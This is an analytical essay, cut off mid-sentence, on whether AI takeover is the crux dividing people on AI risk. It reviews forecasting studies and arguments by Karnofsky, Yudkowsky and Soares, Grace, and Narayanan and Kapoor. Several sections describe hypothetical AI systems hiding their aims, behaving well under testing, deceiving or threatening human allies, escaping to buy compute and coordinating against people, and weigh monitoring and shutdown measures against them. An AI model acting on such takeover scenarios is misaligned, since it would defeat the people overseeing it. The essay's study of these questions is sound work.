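# Is AI takeover the question that divides people on AI risk, and do takeover scenarios help?

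## What "AI takeover" and "crux" mean

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against human wishes. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about takeover, and people who know the arguments well put the risk anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to near certainty. A common explanation is that the two sides disagree about whether AI systems could take control at all. If so, an obvious remedy is to describe in detail how they might do it. Testing either idea requires clear definitions, because people use "takeover" for several outcomes and call a question a "crux" for several reasons.

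The best-known figures on the disagreement date from 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters" (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated the chances of various global disasters and tried to change each other's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

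These medians are a rough guide at best. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. When probabilities are small, estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in the same project, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody in the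 exchange could say how much weaker.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a more recent essay, estimates a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. "Misaligned" means that a system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The essay responds to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose thesis is that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would almost certainly kill everyone. The 2.6% is one person's estimate and lies between the two tournament medians, but the comparison is limited because the tournament question covered only extinction, while the essay's figure also includes disempowerment.

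### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems hold lasting control over the direction of the world as a whole, against people's wishes. This can happen without anyone dying. If a set of AI systems governed the planet indefinitely and let eight billion people live comfortably, but without any power to change the arrangement, that would be a takeover. An AI system that escaped from its developer's servers and caused a week of damage would not have taken over.

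Extinction is a much more demanding outcome than takeover. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary on the 2022 results, explains that the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. It stresses how hard that is to bring about when people live in bunkers, on remote islands and in isolated parts of the Amazon. Takeover might not require killing nearly everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction seems unlikely. The notes add that, on typical worldviews, whether takeover leads to extinction in 10% or 90% of cases should make little difference to what a person does.

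A person can rate takeover likely and extinction unlikely without contradiction. Someone who gives takeover a 40% chance, and thinks one takeover in ten would end in extinction, puts the chance of extinction by this route at 4%. That is close to the median expert's figure in 2022, and a reader who saw only that number would badly misjudge how worried that person is. Something similar happened in a 2023 study of 22 people that followed up the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues note that one of the worried participants lowered a forecast because some of the probability had moved from AI-caused existential catastrophe towards AI "takeover". That participant's expectation that AI would end up in charge had, if anything, grown.

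Forecasters often use the broader term "existential catastrophe", which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that either the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. A world where eight billion people live comfortably but have no power falls outside that definition. Some authors count permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, and by their definition the same world qualifies. Two people who expect the same future can therefore report very different risks.

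Human misuse of AI, such as a dictator using obedient AI systems to rule the world permanently, is a separate danger from AI takeover. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives estimates of 2.6% for misaligned AI and about 8% for people using AI in other ways that lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Misuse could also turn into takeover if, as a participant in the 2023 study remarked, a state misused AI systems and then lost control of them.

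Gradual loss of influence is harder to classify. Firms, courts and ministries might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, because the systems decide better or more cheaply, until people have little say in how the world goes. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues described a similar outcome when they asked in what year, if ever, AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Some participants did not regard that as a bad result. The question didn't specify whether people had wanted the change, which is what separates takeover from delegation. It is delegation if people give up control willingly and can take it back, but takeover if AI systems keep control that people want back, however slowly and peacefully the systems gained it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial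 collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

### Would they, could they, and would people fail to stop them

Even with the outcome fixed, the claim that AI will take over bundles together answers to three questions:

- **Could** AI systems take control? This asks whether systems will exist, within the period at issue, with enough ability and enough access to the world to gain lasting control if they tried and people took only ordinary precautions.
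- **Would** they seek it? This asks whether such systems would have goals that lead them to try.
- Would people **fail to stop** them? This asks whether monitoring, shutdowns, better training, laws and other AI systems on the human side would all fall short.

Each question presupposes a yes to the one before it, so a person's probability of takeover is a product:

P(takeover) = P(could) × P(would, given could) × P(not stopped, given could and would)

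The conditions matter because someone who thinks only very strange systems could take control has to ask what those systems would want, and the goals of today's chatbots may be a poor guide to that. The line between "could" and "fail to stop" is also partly a convention, since a system able to defeat every possible defence would settle both questions.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument differently, into six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that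 loss will be an existential catastrophe. Premises 1 and 2 are part of "could", and premises 3 and 4 correspond to "would". Premise 5 mixes "could" with "fail to stop", because it depends both on how strong the systems are and on whether people correct them in time. Premise 6 is a value judgement about how bad a takeover would be, and has no counterpart in the product above. Carlsmith multiplied his credences in the premises to get about 5%, and later raised the figure to more than 10%.

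"Could they" is the narrow takeover question, the one people have in mind when they hear that sceptics don't believe AI could take over. In actual disputes, people tend to run the three questions together. According to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is about as obvious as a human losing to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any grandmaster. The comparison works for "could", since a much more capable opponent will probably win. But Stockfish plays to win because its programmers built it to, so the comparison doesn't help answer the "would" question, which is whether advanced AI would be playing against humanity at all.

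Sceptics do the same when they argue that the risk is low. One told Rosenberg and colleagues, in a single sentence, that extinction would require someone to create a superintelligence and would require it to be misaligned or malevolent. Both are reasonable grounds for a low probability of extinction, but they answer different questions, and evidence against one doesn't refute the other. A person who says "AI will never take over" may mean that software cannot overpower armies, that it has no reason to want to, or that someone will shut it down. A detailed account of how software might overpower armies addresses only the first of these claims.

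### Crux, double crux and red flag

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's view on a larger question. This usage comes from the rationality community, a loose network of people who try to reason and argue better, many of whom read the forum LessWrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops for that community, defined the term more strictly. Suppose a person believes that middle-school students should wear uniforms (A) because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes (B). B is a crux if finding out that B is false would make the person give up A.

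A double crux is a crux for both sides. The two people disagree about B, and each would change sides on A if B turned out the other way. LessWrong's page *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other does not. Either would switch if shown to be wrong about the crocodiles. In the practice CFAR developed from this idea, the two people state their disagreement in terms of something observable, list their cruxes separately, compare the lists for overlap, and then imagine B settled each way to check that their minds would change. If B is still too vague to investigate, they repeat the process to find a crux of B.

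CFAR treats finding a double crux as progress even before anyone has settled it, because the two people now agree about what their disagreement depends on. It is less clear how often double cruxes exist. *Training Regime Day 9 Double Crux* reports that CFAR's instructors said they had always found one when they looked, though it sometimes took more than five hours. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from people who teach the method.

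The same post notes that a crux can be a conjunction. For example, someone may believe a claim because two historians both attest to it, when neither alone would have been enough. This matters for AI risk because the argument for takeover requires a yes to all three questions, so a single firm no defeats it. A person who rejects the argument may answer no to several of the questions, and changing one answer would leave the other objections in place.

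CFAR's definition also treats beliefs as true or false, while forecasters hold them with degrees of confidence. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for questions with the largest expected effect on a person's forecast, meaning how far each answer would move it, weighted by how likely the person thinks that answer is. They reserve "red flag" for an event that would move a forecast a great deal but that the person thinks unlikely, so its expected effect is small. They observe that people discussing AI often use "crux" for both. A sceptic describing a red flag might sincerely say, "I would be terrified if an AI system seized a national power grid", but think this so unlikely that they expect to learn almost nothing by watching for it.

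### An invented example

Suppose one person is concerned, meaning she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at roughly 10% or more, and another is a sceptic, who puts it at roughly 1% or less. For simplicity, both count only takeover as a catastrophe. The concerned person gives "could" a probability of 0.8, "would" 0.5 and "not stopped" 0.6, which multiply to 24%. The sceptic gives them 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.2%.

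Her total is 120 times his because her answers are 16 times his on "could", 2.5 times on "would" and 3 times on "not stopped", and the answers are multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each question has a share of the gap. The table gives these shares, as well as what each person's total would be if they adopted the other's answer to one question and kept their own answers to the other two.

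| Question | Concerned | Sceptic | Share of gap (logarithms) | Concerned person's new total | Sceptic's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could they? | 0.8 | 0.05 | 58% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Would they? | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Not stopped? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 23% | 8.0% | 0.6% |

"Could" is the largest single source of disagreement between these two, accounting for more than half the gap. If the concerned person adopts the sceptic's view of it, she falls from 24% to 1.5% and is nearly a sceptic, so the question is a crux for her. If a takeover scenario persuades the sceptic to adopt her 0.8, he rises from 0.2% to 3.2%, far below her 24%, because he still doubts that AI systems would seek control and that people would let them have it. He would have to change his mind on all three questions to reach 24%, so "could" is not a double crux.

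His move is much smaller than hers in percentage points, 3 against 22.5, but the two are equal as ratios, since each total changes by a factor of 16. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred a logarithmic measure, arguing that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. One of their sceptics remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A sceptic who thinks this way might find 3.2% alarming and change his views on policy, but everyone who compares headline numbers would still consider him a sceptic.

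The example also shows how a question can be a crux for one person and a red flag for another. If both could learn for certain whether AI systems could take control, a yes would raise the sceptic's forecast twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4%, but he gives that answer only a one-in-twenty chance. A no would lower his forecast to zero. On average, he expects the answer to shift his forecast by about 0.4 percentage points. The concerned person would go to 30% on a yes and to zero on a no, and she gives the no a one-in-five chance, so her expected shift is 9.6 points. She has good reason to want the question investigated, while he has less, at least by this measure, and may reasonably prefer to investigate what AI systems would want.

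This result depends on the numbers, which were chosen to make "could" the largest difference. Another sceptic might give "could" the same 0.8 as the concerned person and only 0.05 to each of the other two questions. His total would also be 0.2%, the same as the first sceptic's, but "could" would account for none of the gap between him and the concerned person. Even the best account of how AI systems might seize power would only support what he already believes.

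## Whether AI systems could take over

The case that AI systems could take control starts by assuming that they try. Its defenders then need five premises:

1. People will be able to run AI systems as very large numbers of copies.
2. Together, the copies will match or exceed human skill in the activities that confer power, such as research, business, persuasion and war.
3. The copies can act in concert.
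4. People could not reliably shut them down in time.
5. The systems could eventually do without human labour.

Writers on the subject seldom list the premises like this, and they don't all rely on the same ones. The two best-known versions of the argument differ on whether a takeover would require many copies working together. A single system might not need millions of copies if it were capable enough, while systems of ordinary ability would need both the copies and the coordination.

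### Human-level systems and superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He compares a large population of such systems to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and so we should worry about the AI systems, even though they have no bodies.

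Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive. He asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and to consider who would win. He thinks anyone who agrees that the AI systems could win should already be worried, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried. He expects that he and people who disagree will talk past each other in almost any conversation about AI. He comes close to treating whether AI systems could take over as the crux of the whole debate, even though it remains open whether they would try.

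Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, which they describe as AI "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They compare humanity fighting such a system to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. One reason they give is that a superintelligence could find strategies and technologies that nobody can anticipate. They also point out that the switches in a computer chip work far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person, and it could copy itself in minutes. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Soares is president, put the gap more starkly on the Clearer Thinking podcast, describing systems as far above us as we are above ants.

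*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional takeover to make the threat concrete, but its authors don't claim to know how a real one would go. According to Adler's review of the book, they consider the particular steps a "hard call", too sensitive to small details for anyone to predict, and the result an easy one.

Their readers have to accept more than Karnofsky's do. They have to believe that AI far beyond human ability is possible, that someone will build it, and that the extra ability would bring overwhelming power. The last claim holds only if human performance in the relevant fields is far below the best possible and a superintelligence could turn ideas into working technology without decades of trial and error. Nobody has seen such a system, so much of the support for these claims comes from analogies with cavalry, ants and chess programs.

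In Karnofsky's version, AI systems have ordinary human ability, so they can't count on inventing a weapon that nobody can counter. They would have to build up numbers and resources inside human society, perhaps over years, without anyone stopping them. Accepting this version therefore means assuming less about AI and more about how badly people would respond to it.

### How many copies

Training an AI system, the process that creates it, takes far more computing power than running the finished system. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore have enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many by using figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which tries to work out how much computing a transformative AI system would need. He assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations,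 and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used for training could instead run

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

copies for a year each, or roughly 300 million. Karnofsky notes that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. He regards it as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could do research on running more copies with the same hardware. Either could take the population into the billions.

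The estimate is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers. The more computing power it takes to create the first human-level system, the more copies its owner can run afterwards, which is why Karnofsky says that a later arrival date would make his figure larger. If developers find a way to train such a system with 10^28 operations, and running it takes as much computing power as before, they could run about 3 million copies at first. That is roughly the size of the US armed forces, but nowhere near enough to rival humanity.

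In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace objects that the total amount of AI labour matters less than how much of it AI systems could spend on taking over. Some AI labour will come from systems that don't pursue goals at all, and most of the rest will go to tasks set by the systems' owners. Only what remains could go towards the systems' own ends, and only part of that towards seizing power. If 1% of Karnofsky's 300 million copies were free to plot, there would be 3 million plotters among 297 million copies doing their jobs. Grace thinks that AI systems with slightly more combined ability than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, and that systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could. The question is how quickly the world would move from the first level to the second, and whether people would gain experience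 of small AI power grabs on the way.

Grace's objection shows that Karnofsky's headline figure can be used to answer the takeover question only if nearly all the copies are on the same side, which he assumed at the outset. It doesn't show that the number of copies will be small.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the whole debate should measure power instead of intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have far more of it than their distant ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools and expect its capabilities to keep growing, perhaps indefinitely, but they see no useful sense in which AI is more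 intelligent than people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the danger into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They say people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step and instead try to ensure that all-powerful systems will be benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. Kapoor made the same argument on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, saying that even capable systems can't wield power in the real world without choices by people and institutions.

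Grace makes a related point by comparing two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks from overseas. Much of Bob's advantage comes from intelligence, but hardly any of that intelligence is his own. He benefits from what millions of other people discovered and passed on, and from banks, telephones and everything else that lets strangers cooperate. A machine with one person's intelligence and no access to any of this would be about as powerful as Alice.

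The same reasoning applies to new weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace points out that it took that long even with von Neumann working on it. Someone who expects a system slightly cleverer than one person to outdo such a project is underestimating the labour required by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

This is a serious problem for any story in which one slightly superhuman system quickly outclasses a civilisation. It weakens Karnofsky's argument much less, because that argument involves 300 million copies, enough to staff the Manhattan Project 3,000 times over. Grace says her reasoning doesn't rule out great progress by a large set of AI systems. Her best guess is that these systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another.

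Grace's doubts about access are harder to answer. A person's power depends on having rights, property, wages and a reputation, and people may choose to give AI systems none of these. Karnofsky expects a large population of skilled AI systems to create a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Grace would reply that the income goes to the systems' owners. A bank clerk may handle millions without being rich. To gain power from this output, the AI systems would have to divert some of it, and their ability to do that would depend mostly on how well people monitor them.

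Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. By the figures she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent. One reply is that humans are too alike in ability for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace counters that in chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between amateurs and players who move at random. That is a good answer for chess, but her evidence about earnings comes from individuals who share one economy, obey the same laws and can hire each other's talents. It suggests that a clever person won't dominate their neighbours, but it has little bearing on a population that outnumbers its rivals or thinks a thousand times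 faster.

How much of an advantage superintelligence would have over humans depends heavily on what Grace calls "headroom", the gap between human performance and the best possible. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and a better mind probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead, because the weather is chaotic. But being slightly better than an opponent can make a big difference in a contest, and a faster mind gets more done when thinking time is the bottleneck. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but says this isn't obvious.

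Narayanan and Kapoor guess the opposite about two skills that feature in many takeover stories, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They complain that existing tests of persuasion ask subjects to give up little or nothing. One example is asking them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. An AI system could do very well on such a test and still be unable to persuade a guard to open a door.

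If both predictions turned out right, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain where else a superintelligence would get its decisive advantage. The predictions would weaken Karnofsky's argument much less, because the systems he describes only need to match people at these skills and outnumber them.

### Acting together against defenders who also have AI

Karnofsky spends little time on how AI systems would coordinate. He says in a footnote that there seem to be many ways, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. He is probably right that communication would be easy. He also assumes that systems belonging to rival companies, armies and governments would pursue the same outcome, and it is harder to see why they would.

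Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning and a prominent sceptic, is associated with the objection that if one AI system turns on people, many others will be defending them. Kraus similarly argues that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them would have reason to prevent any single agent from taking over. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders often benefit more than attackers from powerful tools, since they can search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them before an attacker finds them. They cite Google's use of language models to find security problems in open-source software.

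According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them loyal, so the defenders' AI might join the attackers. Karnofsky similarly argues that a balance of power works among rivals with different aims, but that if the AI systems share an aim that people don't, the outcome depends on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity.

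So the objection and the reply rest on different guesses about how correlated failures would be. Suppose five developers each build a powerful system, and each system has a one-in-five chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, and defenders can nearly always count on at least one aligned system. If all five developers use similar methods with the same hidden flaw, the chance could be as high as 20%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it isn't enough to say that there will be many AI systems. Copies of one model are an extreme case, since they are likely to share any flaw.

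Having some loyal systems may not be enough either. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant pointed out that the first very capable systems would have to be aligned well enough for people to use them against later ones. It would also matter whether attack or defence was easier. Kraus thinks alignment may be less difficult than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. That seems reasonable, because a conspiracy of billions is fragile if even a small share of its members would report it, provided people believe the report.

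### Shutting the systems down in time

Karnofsky concedes that a takeover would be harder because people own the buildings and the power supply, and could switch dangerous AI off. The systems would need somewhere to run that people could not, or would not, switch off. He suggests that they might get it with the help of human allies, whom they could reward, deceive or threaten, or by seeming to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. Meanwhile, most of them would behave well. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless, isolated attacks until it sees a chance to win together. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars also go from peace to fighting quickly.

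He thinks building only a few human-level systems would not remove the danger as long as large amounts of computing power remained for sale. Carl Shulman, a researcher he quotes, describes that situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could buy computing power to run more copies of itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of this kind leave out most of what engineers know about control. Operators can audit a system before they use it and monitor it afterwards. They can install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and follow the rule of "least privilege" by giving it access only to what its task requires. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could check the outputs and messages of more advanced ones for signs of malice. He also observes that people could have strengthened every barrier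 the AI overcomes in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give a new system serious responsibilities only after it has done well with minor ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone considered letting it run a factory.

This argument is convincing for systems that blunder, but it doesn't deal with the kind Karnofsky describes, which can tell it is being tested and behaves well until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading AI models. They call it an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. Those are real advantages, but engineers don't solve every problem before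 it does damage. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate, deeper analysis. That is a large omission for a question about who could overpower whom, though it would be a sensible limit for most questions about technology and society.

A further objection is that AI will gain ability and influence slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and work practices. They also cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now two years old, but they rely more on a general claim that adoption is slowest where errors are most dangerous. Even *AI is not normal technology*,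 a LessWrong reply that argues they understate AI's impact, agrees that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and airlines protects people from a takeover only if AI systems would need those organisations to carry it out. A takeover might be easier through the least careful organisations, which tend to adopt new technology first.

AI systems' abilities could also grow faster than their use. Some people expect AI systems to design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until the result is far beyond human understanding. Grace replies that feedback loops run at different speeds. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this hasn't led to runaway progress. She wants evidence that this loop would be fast, and says she knows of no strong reason to expect very rapid growth around the human level.

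Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger doesn't depend entirely on speed, because any system that people can test without risking their lives operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. A method that works on the safe system may fail on the dangerous one, just as a spacecraft that passes every test on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus questions whether safe and dangerous systems are so sharply divided. If ability rises in small steps, each generation will be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and people can use what they learned from one to make the next safer.

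Kraus has the stronger argument here if people use the extra time that gradual progress would give them. They would have more chances to notice mistakes, but also more time to become dependent on AI. A company that can switch off its AI systems this year with only a week of disruption might go bankrupt if it did so in ten years.

### Doing without human labour

AI systems run on chips that people make. People also dig the mines, maintain the power stations and drive the lorries that the chip factories depend on. If a misaligned system killed everyone while it still needed this work, it would soon lose its power supply. Sceptics see this dependence as a strong reason to doubt that AI could take over.

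In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher describes how the need for human labour limits political power. Companies, governments and armies fail if their people stop working for them. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do. Fisher is mainly worried about human leaders who could replace their workers and soldiers with obedient machines, but the same check applies to AI systems for as long as institutions still need people.

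One reply is that AI systems could take control while they still need human labour. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of the people they rule. They obtain it with wages, laws and force, and AI systems could do the same. Many of the workers might not know whom they were working for, since a firm that secretly served an AI system would still pay its staff. Refusing to work is effective only when people know that they should refuse and enough of them act together.

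The other reply is that people will remove the check themselves. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and thinks the systems could end up controlling large numbers of robots and weapons. If so, they could wait for people to finish building an industrial base rather than build one in secret.

How long they would wait is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows exists only in its habits and employees' heads, so AI systems would have to learn it industry by industry, and sometimes firm by firm. Grace says something similar about factories, which embody knowledge that even their owners may be unable to write down. Experiments on people and the physical world also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. Grace imagines a short golden age in which research speeds up wherever thinking was the bottleneck,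 but medicine stays slow.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could get around most of this. According to Kraus, they expect it to extract far more from existing data than people have, to use simulations in place of many experiments, and to use its first real experiments to build faster laboratories. It would make its designs sturdier than necessary to allow for what it didn't know. In their story, it eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves, after which it no longer needs human industry. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed research up a great deal, but doubts that such factories would be easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately cleverer than people. The superintelligence version is hard to judge here, because readers have to estimate how much of engineering is thinking and how much is waiting for results.

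Sceptics also point out that it would be hard to kill or subdue eight billion people spread over every continent, but this is a much weaker objection to takeover than to extinction. Governments control hundreds of millions of people with much smaller forces, and AI systems could take over by controlling existing institutions from the top. They might not need to win a war if attacking their strongholds were dangerous enough. Karnofsky notes that many fairly small countries already deter attack in this way. A police force of machines would also lack the reluctance that Fisher counts on from soldiers.

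AI systems depend on human industry, so a sudden catastrophe in the near future looks unlikely, and a misaligned system has a reason to keep people alive and working. This dependence is much weaker evidence against a slow takeover, because it lasts only until people have automated the work.

### Facts and judgements

Some parts of this dispute depend on facts that people can observe now or as the technology develops. Developers will know how many copies of a new system they can run, because they will know its training and operating costs. Researchers can compare AI with trained people at forecasting and persuasion, as Narayanan and Kapoor invite them to. They can also test whether separate systems collude and how well companies' defences hold against their current systems. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and those incidents are evidence on both questions. Anyone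 can count the factories, mines and power stations that run without staff, and a change in that number would probably be visible years in advance.

Other parts depend on judgement about systems that don't exist. Nobody can measure how far a system could surpass the best human strategists, or how quickly a superintelligence could develop new technology. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether people could contain a system that understands the trial better than they do. Yudkowsky and Soares need answers to all of these questions. Karnofsky needs fewer, but he has to assume that hundreds of millions of systems would share an aim and hide it. Grace listed every gap she could find and still considered the risk a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone became convinced that disaster was overwhelmingly likely.

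The two sides also disagree about how much evidence from current AI systems can reveal about the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurements settled the matter. They think AI research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind the worry hold for the systems people actually build. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the assumptions to hold only once systems are far more capable, when it would be too late to learn from the result. Ten years of well-behaved AI systems could therefore reassure sceptics without reassuring people who are already concerned.

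## What studies of the disagreement have found

Someone who finds the case for AI takeover weak may rate the risk low for a different reason, so people can argue about takeover without learning whether it is what divides them. Two teams have studied the disagreement itself. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both sides what would change their minds. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, collected arguments from eight years of podcast interviews and looked for the points where those arguments conflict. Neither team set out to test the takeover question in particular, but both gathered evidence that bears on it.

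### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

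The work ran through April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading essays by Karnofsky, and they questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

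At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The most worried sceptic finished at 2%, below the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%.

Much of that small movement had little to do with the debate. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they expected. A fourth, mentioned earlier, went from 65% to 55% after shifting some probability from catastrophe to takeover. This participant gave a 10% chance of a takeover without extinction, which the main question didn't count.

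The institute found moderate evidence that the two sides had not simply misunderstood each other. When it asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents said themselves. But a reader commenting on the institute's post noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

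That omission may matter a good deal. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi observed that sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction, multiply their probabilities and get a low probability of extinction. Teshi and many others in the concerned group do the same with the steps that lead to survival, and get a low probability of survival. Both methods are legitimate and would give the same answer if the conditional probabilities were accurate. In practice, people tend to treat the outcome whose steps they haven't listed as the default. Asking whether AI systems could take over, whether they would try and whether people would fail to stop them follows the sceptics' method, and may make takeover look less likely than asking what would have to happen to prevent it.

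### Measuring a crux

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

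The institute scored the questions in two ways. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it as

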